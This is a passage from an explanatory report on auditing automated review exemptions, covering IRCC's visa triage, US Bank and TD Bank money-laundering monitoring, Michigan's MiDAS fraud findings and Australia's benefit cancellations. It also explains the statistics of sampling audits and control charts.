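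Those 250 would still be exemptions by design, because the approved rules let them through. The daily check tests whether the rules are good. An auditor should use a rule replay to find applications that the software approved against its rules. A replay can cover all 55,000 cases with little extra effort.

Like a high approval rate, the 99.5% figure doesn't show that officers read the files. The sample contains only applicants whom the software found eligible, so an officer who approved everybody without reading would agree with it 100% of the time. Hiding the software's answer stops officers from deferring to it, but doesn't make them read the file. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal IRCC figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. IRCC could test how careful the re-checks are by adding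 planted cases to the sample.

An officer who re-checks the model's approvals may also agree with a wrong one, because the model learned from officers' past decisions. If officers have long been too trusting of a certain kind of applicant, both may make the same mistake. Visitors' conduct after arrival is more independent evidence. IRCC tracks people who break the terms of their stay, and McEvenue and Mann call the rate of such outcomes "very low" but give no number.

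### What IRCC has not published

IRCC hasn't published the share of automatic approvals that it currently re-checks. Its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) mentions only "a certain percentage". No agreement rate has been published for any period after February 2020, so none is available for the model that has covered the rest of the world since 2022.

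The department also hasn't published the number of disagreements, how they vary by country or rule, or what it did about them. It says it has tested the data for bias, but it hasn't released the results. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has examined whether the sorting system produces uneven outcomes. The 99.5% is an early figure from the department that runs the system, and outsiders can't check whether it still holds.

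Immigration New Zealand publishes more than Canada's immigration department does, so the public can see that some groups fell short of its quality target. Its *Visa decision quality ratings report* gives a quality rating of 88.7% for temporary visas in the third quarter of 2022 and notes that nine of the 16 groups sampled met the 90% target. These ratings measure how well staff handled applications, so they aren't comparable with Canada's 99.5%.

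### How many cases to check

In a sampling audit, the auditor fully checks a random sample of decisions to estimate the rate of lapses among all decisions. Depending on the audit, a lapse could be a skipped review or the automatic approval of an application that a careful officer would have refused.

If a share *p* of all cases are lapses, each randomly chosen case has a probability of 1 − p of being sound. For a sample of *n* cases:

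chance of finding at least one lapse = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of cases are lapses, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, because the chance of including none is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

Auditors often have the reverse problem. They have checked a sample, found nothing wrong, and want to know how bad things could still be. The usual answer is the 95% upper limit, which is the lapse rate at which a clean sample would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 cases:

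(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

An auditor who finds no lapses in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the lapse rate is no higher than about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases checked. A limit of 1% may still be too high, since it would allow 550 lapses in 55,000 approvals.

If the auditor finds one lapse in the 300 cases, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if the auditor finds two, it rises to about 2.1%. The auditor should fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks acceptable produces a limit that is too low.

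These limits depend almost entirely on the number of cases the auditor checks, not their share of the total. A sample of 300 is nearly as informative about a million decisions as about 10,000. A fixed percentage like IRCC's 10% therefore gives very precise results for large groups but poor ones for small groups. Suppose the software approves 200 applicants from a small country, ten of them wrongly. A 10% sample would contain 20 cases and have about a one-in-three chance of missing all ten errors.

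### When lapses are rare

Suppose the software approves 10,000 applicants, 40 of them (0.4%) wrongly. A sample that would easily reveal a 5% error rate will often include none of the 40.

| Cases checked | Chance of finding a lapse if 5% are lapses | Chance of finding a lapse if 0.4% are lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95% | 21% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 70% |
| 750 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An auditor who checked 59 of the 10,000 would have about a four-in-five chance of finding no wrong approvals. The auditor might then report only that result, which would be true but misleading. The report should also include the upper limit on the error rate, which for 59 clean cases is about 5%, or 500 wrong approvals.

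(The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same case twice. Since that doesn't happen in practice, about 720 cases would be enough for a 95% chance, not 750.)

Finding a lapse is also much easier than measuring the rate. A sample of 750 would include three of the 40 wrong approvals on average, but could easily include one or six. To estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need to check about 6,000 of the 10,000 cases. Checking 10%, as IRCC did, would give a better than 98% chance of finding at least one wrong approval, but only a rough idea of how many there were.

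These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every lapse in the sample. If they catch only half, the 40 wrong approvals are as hard to detect as 20 would be with perfect review, and the auditor needs about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of detecting one. The upper limit for 300 clean cases also doubles, from 1% to 2%. An auditor can therefore learn more by reviewing fewer cases carefully than by rushing through a large sample.

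The cases must also be drawn at random from the whole period. If an auditor checks 100 cases from each of three days, the sample will miss a faulty update that lasted a week in some other month. IRCC's daily sampling avoids this problem.

### Sampling by risk group

An auditor who knows where lapses are most likely can find them by checking fewer cases. The auditor divides the decisions into groups, samples each group separately and checks a larger share of the risky ones. Statisticians call this stratified sampling.

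Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 approvals went to returning visitors, ten of them wrongly, and 1,000 went to applicants under a new rule, 30 of them wrongly. A simple random sample of 300 would include only about 30 new-rule cases and would have a 70% chance of including at least one wrongful approval. If the auditor instead takes 150 from each group, the chance rises to about 99%.

The auditor then has to allow for the uneven sampling when estimating the total:

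estimated lapses = sum, over all groups, of group size × (lapses found ÷ cases checked)

If the auditor finds five lapses among the new-rule cases and none among the returning visitors, the estimate is 1,000 × 5/150 + 9,000 × 0/150, or about 33 wrong approvals. Dividing five by 300 would give a rate of 1.7%, or 167 wrong approvals, about four times the true number.

A smaller sample leaves the auditor less certain about the larger group. If a check of 150 returning visitors finds no lapses, the upper limit on the lapse rate is 2%, which would be 180 lapses among all 9,000. An auditor who thinks the returning visitors are safe is relying partly on the assumption behind the grouping, so it's unwise to cut their sample too far.

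For visitor visas, an auditor could sample approvals separately for each sorting rule. Checking 59 approvals under each of the five Tier 1 rules for China would mean reviewing 295 cases. For each rule, this would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong approval if 5% of its approvals were wrong. The auditor should also sample cases that only just qualified for the exemption as a separate group, just as banks test transactions just below an alert threshold.

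### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person decides the case without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. Das and colleagues report that, according to IRCC's visitor-visa assessment, officers don't receive the system's analysis or learn its rules. In IRCC's work-permit system, however, officers get a spreadsheet that includes the sorting result, and IRCC relies on training to stop the result from influencing them.

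Officials at Canada's foreign ministry warned about this kind of influence when they reviewed another work-permit model. They thought officers who knew the software had approved eligibility might be less strict about admissibility, according to IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. IRCC responded that staff would fully assess a random sample twice a week. It had also left the sorting rules out of the user manual, but the software's result could still influence an officer who knew it.

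Tao doubts that the visitor-visa officers are unaware of the result, because they can infer it from the work they are given. An officer asked to assess eligibility can tell that the file is in Tier 2 or 3, and one asked to check only admissibility can tell that the software has approved eligibility.

This is a bigger problem for ordinary Tier 1 files than for the daily sample. Tao's records show that the sampled files went through the usual Tier 2 review, so an officer would probably have taken them for Tier 2 cases. The officer then wouldn't know that the software had approved the file, but may also have been more suspicious of it than it deserved. If so, the 99.5% figure slightly understates how often officers would agree with the software if they had no expectations.

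To keep a re-review blind, an organisation has to remove any notes or labels the software added and mix the sampled cases into a queue where they don't stand out. It should also choose the sample by computer, so that staff can't leave out awkward files, and keep a list of the selected cases, so that missed re-reviews can be noticed.

When the second reviewer disagrees with the software, either may be wrong, so a third person should settle the case, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. The rate of these disagreements should also be compared with how often two officers disagree about the same file. If reviewers disagree with the software on 0.5% of simple applications, that may reflect ordinary differences in judgement if officers disagree with each other just as often, but it points to a problem with the rules if officers almost never do.

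### Separate samples for exempt and reviewed cases

A sample drawn from all of an organisation's decisions is a weaker check on automatic approvals than a sample of the same size drawn only from those approvals. If an auditor had taken 300 of the 160,000 visitor-visa applications, only about 103 would have been automatic approvals. Finding nothing wrong with those 103 would put an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate for automatic approvals, not the 1% that the full sample size suggests.

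The auditor also checks different things in each group. For an automatic approval, the auditor checks whether the approved rule covered the case and whether the applicant was eligible. For a case that went to an officer, the auditor checks whether the officer actually examined it and whether the decision was right.

Combining the two groups can also create a false trend. Suppose 0.4% of automatic approvals and 6% of officers' decisions are wrong. With 55,000 automatic approvals and 105,000 officer decisions, the combined error rate is 4.1%. If IRCC changed the rules so that each group had 80,000 cases, and error rates within each group stayed the same, the combined rate would fall to 3.2%. IRCC could report an improvement even though neither the software nor the officers had become more accurate.

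IRCC's daily check covers only applicants the software approved, so it can't find those whom officers wrongly refused. In its response to the peer review of the work-permit model, the department acknowledged a risk that officers would refuse the remaining applicants more often once the model was in use. An auditor could test for wrong refusals by giving other officers a random mix of approved and refused files from Tiers 2 and 3, without showing them the original decisions.

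Comparing refusal rates before and after the launch would not be enough because, as with approval rates, exempting the easy cases changes the mix of applications that officers see. Suppose officers used to refuse 132 of 1,000 applications, or 13.2%. If the software then approves 340 that officers would have approved anyway, they will refuse the same 132 out of 660, or 20%.

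## Unreviewed transactions at US Bank and TD Bank

US Bank and TD Bank both used software to detect money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legitimate funds. US Bank re-checked a sample of its exempt transactions, as IRCC did with its exempt cases. IRCC found few problems, but US Bank found many and stopped testing. TD Bank's US business left whole types of payment out of its checks for more than a decade.

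### How monitoring software chooses what people see

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Large banks handle far too many payments for people to read, so they use software to pick some out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on TD Bank, which the bank agreed was accurate, describes the usual process.

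1. **Filter.** The software runs transactions through a set of rules, called scenarios. One scenario might look for more than $10,000 arriving in a personal account within five days.
2. **Alert.** If a transaction or group of transactions meets a scenario's conditions, the software creates an alert.
3. **Review.** An analyst looks at the alert and either closes it or passes it on for investigation.
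4. **Report.** If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report, or SAR.

Some systems also score transactions. US Bank's software, SearchSpace, gave each one a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer, and only the highest scores led to alerts.

Investigators normally look only at transactions that trigger an alert. The alert scenarios and thresholds are therefore the bank's review rule, and any transaction below the threshold is exempt.

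Much of this software applies fixed rules that few people would call AI, but the audit problem is the same either way, as with Cigna's list of codes. The record of an exempt transaction has no reviewer's name, and the auditor has to find out who chose the threshold and why.

### Alert quotas at US Bank

US Bank set SearchSpace to produce a fixed number of scored alerts each month, as the software's vendor had recommended. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which US Bank's parent company accepted as accurate, the quota fell from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing.

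With a quota, unlike a threshold, whether an investigator sees a particular transaction depends on how many other suspicious transactions there are that month. Suppose that any transaction scoring above 80 warrants review. A quota of 500 covers them all in a month with 400 such transactions, but leaves out 1,500 in a month with 2,000.

The bank also ran 22 written rules, which it called queries, and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. Another setting stopped a query from producing an alert on any account that had already had one in the past 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) cites a limited review of three queries in 2013, which concluded that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating.

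The bank set the caps according to how many staff it had. For much of the period it had only 25 to 30 investigators, and as early as 2005 it acknowledged in its own documents that the caps were "increasingly based on staffing levels". FinCEN found that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

A committee decided each reduction in the quota and project memos recorded it, so the shrinking quota was a bad design chosen by people with authority, not policy drift. The bank's wire transfer alerts are harder to classify. In June 2013 the software flagged more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. Staff called this "triage", but the bank had no written procedure for it until its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked about it in April 2014. Without an approved rule, an auditor couldn't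 tell whether the other customers were exempt or whether the bank had skipped their reviews.

A new head of anti-money-laundering ordered an end to the quota on scored alerts soon after he arrived in 2012. In February 2013 the bank replaced the quota with a score threshold, but set it to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. An auditor who looked only at the settings would have seen a threshold instead of a quota and might have thought the problem was fixed.

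### What the tests below the threshold found

Below-threshold testing is a sampling audit of the exempt cases closest to the alert threshold. The bank samples transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert, and investigators review them as if they had triggered one. If many lead to SARs, the threshold is too high. The bank should then lower it and test just below the new threshold, repeating this until the reviews lead to few SARs.

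US Bank ran these tests on several of its queries from at least 2007. In a December 2009 memo, the head of anti-money-laundering told the chief compliance officer that 17 of the 47 items tested so far had led to a SAR. (The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests reported SAR rates of 30% to 80% over the past year for the four queries tested. FinCEN gives an average of 50% for the same year.

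These rates apply only to transactions near the threshold, because the memo describes items less than 10% outside it. Transactions further below the threshold were probably less suspicious, and the bank's later look-back supports this. The bank re-examined transactions from the six months before it fixed each problem, which produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 SARs, or about one SAR for every 11 alerts. The comparison is rough, because one SAR can cover several alerts and the look-back included money transfers that the bank hadn't monitored at all. Those SARs covered transactions worth $719 million. The caps had lasted at least five years, so the bank probably missed many more suspicious transactions.

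Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. Around April 2012, it stopped the tests instead.

The reason recorded in the committee's minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found by testing would eventually cross the threshold anyway and be reviewed then. The employee who wrote the minutes knew that the real reason was the high SAR rates, and left it out partly because the OCC might ask to see the minutes. The analysis behind the recorded reason used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it had crossed the threshold. It also did not account for how long those who did cross would have waited for a review.

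The decision to stop was recorded with a date and a reason, and was supported by a committee. An auditor could have discovered that the reason was false by asking for the analysis. The test results would also have been a warning, since an organisation rarely has a good reason to drop a check that keeps finding problems.

US Bank agreed to pay $613 million in penalties to several agencies, according to MPR News' *U.S. Bank fined $613M for charges relating to money laundering protections* (2018). Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after two years if the bank kept to the agreement.

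### The payments TD Bank didn't monitor

US Bank's software examined most of the transactions it exempted, while TD Bank's never received most of the bank's transactions. After about 2011, TD Bank's software monitored no domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most US wages and bill payments. The software also left out most checks, transfers between TD accounts and many other types of transaction.

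Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, TD's software failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These were more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion.

The two percentages differ because the unmonitored payments were smaller, averaging about $1,250, while the monitored ones averaged about $5,000. TD had done no systematic analysis since 2008 to separate lower-risk transactions from higher-risk ones, which weakens any defense of the exclusions based on payment size. The U.S. Department of Justice does accept that the excluded transactions included both kinds.

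Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. Some of this was cash, so the missing ACH and check monitoring doesn't explain all of it. In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. It agreed to pay $1.8 billion to resolve the criminal case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

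### Who knew, and how the gaps lasted

People at TD knew about the ACH gap for at least 12 years. In 2012 the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff proposed new scenarios, but an executive in the global anti-money-laundering group rejected them. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and check monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. Some senior leaders in the anti-money-laundering groups also knew about the gap.

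FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds details to those in TD's guilty pleas, and TD neither admits nor denies these additions. An internal assessment in 2017 reported that domestic ACH payments were not actively monitored. The executive responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act had delegated approval of these assessments to subordinates. Later assessments wrongly reported that the software covered ACH payments, when it covered only international ones. FinCEN found no evidence that anyone told the boards of directors about the gaps until late in the period, though the boards did know of other weaknesses in the monitoring programme.

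When a regulator found the gap, TD replied that it had always rated ACH payments as low risk. TD later couldn't find any document supporting the exclusion. The claim also conflicts with the "medium" rating from 2012.

Other gaps began as temporary measures. In about 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Switching them off may have been authorised, but leaving them off for 11 years looks more like policy drift because it departed from the stated plan.

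New products also created gaps. TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, in 2017. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal accounts only above $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but customers could move no more than $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so Zelle payments alone could hardly ever trigger an alert. TD executives nevertheless told the OCC in 2021 that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. An auditor could have exposed the problem by checking whether the largest Zelle payments a customer could make would trigger an alert.

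The budget helped keep all of these gaps open. TD expected each department's costs to stay flat from year to year, and new scenarios would have produced more alerts and required more analysts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank removed at least nine scenarios between 2014 and 2022 and added none. When nearly every change in a change log reduces review, an auditor should ask whether cost is the reason for the rule.

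TD knew about US Bank's 2018 settlement too. After it, the executive who would later run TD's Bank Secrecy Act compliance told an oversight committee that TD did a lot of testing below each threshold, whereas US Bank had chosen to stop. But TD had also effectively stopped by then, and from 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

A rule replay on the monitoring system's log would have missed the ACH gap, because the payments weren't in the log. The auditor needs a complete list of transactions from the bank's accounting records to compare with the types that the monitoring software receives. TD made a similar comparison in 2023, while preparing to replace its software. According to FinCEN, one presentation to executives showed that the new system would cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw at least four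 such presentations, but the bank took no steps to reduce the risk until a regulator learned of the gaps.

FinCEN has since required an independent search of TD's old transactions for missed SARs and a review of which staff failed to pass on what they knew. In December 2026, TD was still working on its U.S. remediation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

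### Testing whether an exemption is legitimate

In both cases the software worked as configured, so an auditor needs evidence about the exemption itself. The US Bank statement describes part of the standard, which is that managers should test alert thresholds and document why they suit the bank's risks. The two cases suggest five things to ask for.

- **A risk-based reason.** It should explain why the exempt cases are less likely to involve crime, or would do less harm if they did.
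- **An authorised decision.** Someone with the power to accept the risk should have approved the exemption, knowing what it covered.
- **A date.** It shows whether the approval came before the exempt transactions. A temporary exemption also needs an end date.
- **An owner.** A named person should be responsible for the exemption now, even if the person who approved it has left.
- **Evidence of rechecking.** This means recent test results, and a record of what the organisation did about them.

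| Evidence | US Bank's alert limits | TD Bank's exclusion of domestic ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based reason | Partly, for scored alerts; staffing drove the limits | TD claimed low risk but found no document to support it |
| Authorised decision | A committee lowered the quota | An executive refused to add monitoring in 2012; TD found no record justifying the original exclusion |
| Date | Project memos recorded the reductions in the quota | Unclear, between 2008 and about 2011 |
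| Owner | The compliance department | Unclear; the responsible executive thought the technology was outside her remit |
| Evidence of rechecking | Tests until 2012, whose results the bank didn't act on | No systematic review after 2008 |

US Bank's limits were better than TD's exclusion, although both were unacceptable. A bad exemption can be well documented, so the reason for it and the test results deserve the most attention.

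US Bank needed more investigators, because one in two reviews in its below-threshold tests led to a SAR. A bank could object that staffing is a legitimate consideration, since no bank can investigate everything and the law asks for monitoring in proportion to risk. US Bank made a similar argument when it cut its scored alerts so that investigators could concentrate on its queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. But it then capped the biggest queries too. The objection would be convincing if only one in 200 of the below-threshold reviews had led to a SAR.

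### Measuring how much a rule has changed

Drift is easier to stop early, and an auditor can measure it with a rule replay. Suppose the share of an organisation's cases exempt from review rises from 60% in January to 75% in June. The cases may have become simpler, or the exemption rule may have become looser. The auditor can separate these effects by running January's rule on June's cases.

| Rule | Cases | Share exempt |
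|---|---|---|
| January's | January's | 60% |
| January's | June's | 64% |
| June's | June's | 75% |

Only the cases change between the first two rows, so different cases account for 64 − 60 = 4 points of the increase. Only the rule changes between the last two, so the changed rule accounts for the other 75 − 64 = 11 points. Those 11 points represent 1,100 cases in June that would have been sent to a person under January's rule.

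Approved changes have to account for the 11 points. Suppose the only one was a higher threshold for returning customers, which a manager signed in March. The auditor adds it to January's rule, applies the updated rule to June's cases and gets 72%. The approved change explains 8 of the 11 points. The other 3 are policy drift that nobody approved, affecting about 300 cases a month.

These are net figures. A difference of 1,100 could mean that the new rule exempts 1,300 cases that used to need a review and requires a review of 200 that didn't. Drift can also leave the exempt share unchanged, for example if someone swaps one exempt group for another of the same size. The auditor should therefore list the individual cases on which the two rules disagree.

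The split also depends slightly on the order of the steps. If June's rule would have exempted 70% of January's cases, an auditor who first applied that rule to January's cases would attribute 10 points to the change in the rule and 5 to the change in cases. Using June's cases makes more sense for finding the people or payments affected now.

The third row should also come from a replay. If June's rule exempts 75% of cases but the log shows no review for 78%, the extra 3 percentage points are skipped reviews.

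The 4 points that come from different cases may still need attention. When TD's customers started using Zelle, a replay would have attributed any rise in the exempt share to different cases because the rules hadn't changed, but the old exemption now also covered a product its designers never considered. Similarly, if a bank has a quota of 500 alert reviews a month and its transactions double, the share it reviews halves without any change to the settings.

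### Control charts and false alarms

Replaying old rules every day may be too much work, but an organisation can easily track the exempt share and investigate when it moves. Factories have long used control charts for this purpose. The chart has a centre line at the normal level and a limit on each side, and a point outside the limits prompts an investigation. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual limits are:

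p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a normal exempt share of 60% and 1,000 cases a week, the limits are about 55.4% and 64.6%. A jump to 75% would exceed the upper limit in the first week.

About one point in 370 will fall outside these limits by chance, so a single weekly chart would give a false alarm about once every seven years. An organisation with 200 weekly charts, for different rules and branches, would get one about every two weeks, and staff who investigate many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. If the formula used 2 instead of 3, the limits would be narrower and each weekly chart would give two or three false alarms a year.

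A chart with wide limits is slow to reveal small changes. If the true share rose from 60% to 62% and stayed there, the chart would take about 24 weeks on average to show it. Many organisations add a second signal, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the centre line. This signal would take about 13 weeks to show the same change. Using both signals on one weekly chart would give a false alarm roughly every three years.

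The formula assumes cases are independent, but real transactions rise and fall together on paydays and holidays. With a million transactions a week, the calculated limits would be only 0.15 percentage points either side of 60%, and ordinary weeks would fall outside them. A large bank should set its limits from the variation it has seen between normal weeks.

A chart can't show whether the normal level was acceptable. TD's unmonitored share could have stayed near 92% for years without triggering an alarm. A very steady line can itself be suspicious, as when US Bank produced 500 scored alerts every month while its business grew.

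### What US model-risk guidance covers in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued new guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaces the main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement about models used to combat money laundering.

The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they won't criticise a bank for departing from it. But they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which would include both US Bank and TD.

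It does describe good practice that bears on these cases. Banks should normally validate a model before using it, then monitor whether it still works as products, customers and markets change. Independent experts with enough influence to get changes made should challenge the model. Banks should also document their models adequately, and the agencies describe keeping an inventory of models as common practice. US Bank fell well short of this. The employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign that he had reviewed it, assuring the colleague that he wasn't vouching for anything.

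The definition of a model leaves out much of the software in this section. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes fixed rule-based processes without such theory. SearchSpace's scoring would probably count as a model, but a scenario that flags deposits above $10,000 probably wouldn't, unless perhaps the bank had used statistics to set the figure. Excluding ACH payments was a decision about which data to put into the software, so a review of the scenarios alone could miss it.

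The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call new and rapidly evolving. A bank that used an AI agent to close alerts would have to rely on its own risk management to decide what controls the agent needs. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*, the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative AI and AI agents.

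The Bank Secrecy Act still requires banks to have internal controls and independent testing for whatever the guidance omits, whether or not their software counts as a model. According to Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance*, Bank of America's $1.2 billion deal with the Treasury over anti-money-laundering failures has reminded compliance officers that they need proper oversight of monitoring technology.

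## Benefit decisions made without a person in Michigan and Australia

An unreviewed decision in public benefits can take away a person's income, whereas customers lost nothing when US Bank and TD Bank let their payments through unreviewed. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, in most cases without any staff member looking at the file. From 2022 to 2024, software in Australia cancelled jobseekers' payments without anyone making a judgement that the law had begun to require.

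### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a $52 million system called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Bridge Michigan reports that it was designed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review from the claims process. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases going back as far as 2007.

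Claimants who later sued in federal court described the process.

1. **Mismatch.** MiDAS compared claimants' reports of their income with employers' wage records and flagged differences.
2. **Questionnaire.** The system sent the claimant multiple-choice questions, including whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. The claimant had ten days to answer.
3. **Default.** If the claimant didn't answer in time, or picked an answer that the program treated as an admission, MiDAS recorded fraud.
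4. **Penalty.** The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to 400%. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

At the full penalty, someone who had received $2,000 in benefits would owe $10,000 before interest. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. The default was then to treat their failure to reply as proof that they had meant to cheat.

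Many of the mismatches arose because employers reported pay by the quarter and the agency averaged it over all 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so the worker appears to have hidden $500 of income in each of those eight weeks.

Smaller differences could have the same result. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer had reported what she actually earned each week. MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud, and the state took her income tax refund.

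Michigan had chosen to let the software decide, so these findings were intended exemptions. When claimants began to challenge the findings, lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the accusations, according to the University of Michigan (2024). A rule replay would have found that most of the findings followed the rule, but it wouldn't have revealed this lack of evidence.

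### What the state found when it checked

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015 and later re-examined its findings. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who had not appealed. The numbers of reversals below are calculated from its percentages.

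| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed | Cases reversed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The state said it would refund $20.8 million, as reported in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

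A reversal here means the agency withdrew the finding of fraud. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to defraud anyone. The 85% is therefore an error rate for accusations of fraud, and the share of people who owed nothing was lower.

Press reports often give a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier, incomplete review described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state had by then checked 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. The rate for cases with staff involvement also fell, from 47.5% partway through the work to 44% at the end. Partial results can mislead unless reviewers take the cases in random order.

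The 44% is a poor result for human involvement. Investigators had handled about 9,900 false accusations, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) points to a likely reason. In 72% of the reversals among the first 14,454 staff-involved cases, the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages. The investigators seem to have accepted the same misleading figures that had triggered the software. Even a careful investigator could have reached the wrong answer from such a file without asking the employer which weeks the person had worked.

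The label is also vague. The agency spoke of "some level of staff involvement", which could cover anything from interviewing the claimant to forwarding a letter. In May 2017 it put about 28,000 cases in this group, but the final count in August was 22,589, and the August announcement doesn't explain the difference. An auditor would need to know what the investigator did in each case before counting it as reviewed.

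### Different cases in the two groups

Michigan didn't assign cases to the two groups at random, so involving a person may not explain why the error rate was 44% rather than 85%. Whatever led the agency to refer a case to an investigator may also have made the accusation more likely to be true.

For example, the agency might have sent cases to an investigator mainly when the claimant had answered the questionnaire. Suppose 90% of fraud findings were wrong when the claimant never replied and 40% were wrong when the claimant did, whoever made the finding. Suppose also that 90% of the computer-only group never replied, compared with 8% of the investigators' group. The error rates would then be:

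computer only: 0.90 × 90% + 0.10 × 40% = 85%

with an investigator: 0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × 40% ≈ 44%

These are the same rates Michigan reported, even though the investigators in this example made no difference. But if the agency referred the most confusing cases to investigators, they may have prevented more errors than the comparison suggests.

A fair test would randomly assign flagged cases to the software alone or to the software and an investigator. The agency would hold all penalties until a second reviewer had decided each case without knowing which route it had taken. Michigan's reviewers worked for the agency that had made the accusations, and by 2017 the agency was under heavy public pressure to correct them, which may have affected how the reviewers treated borderline cases.

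### The case against the state

Affected claimants brought a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A lower court dismissed it, and the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. The dispute was about the deadline for suing, which the Supreme Court counted from the day the state took a claimant's money rather than from the date of the fraud notice. Someone who never saw the notice might first learn of the accusation when a tax refund failed to arrive.

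In July 2022 the court held that the claimants could seek money damages from the state for taking their property without due process, which includes proper notice and a chance to respond. The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the claimants' allegations were true. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

The due process claim means an auditor also has to check whether the claimant was notified, which a record of human review doesn't show. Even a careful investigator can't make up for a notice that never arrived, so the record should also include when and how the agency notified the claimant and whether they replied.

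### An Australian law that changed from "must" to "may"

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people who don't complete the tasks required for their unemployment payments, such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and the agency Services Australia makes the payments. Contracted employment services companies, known as providers, deal with most jobseekers and report missed tasks.

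Jobseekers who keep missing tasks enter the "Penalty Zone", where they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, explains what happened after the third.

1. The provider reported the failure.
2. A Services Australia officer decided whether the jobseeker had a reasonable excuse.
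3. If the officer found no excuse and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment at once. The jobseeker had to wait four weeks and apply again.

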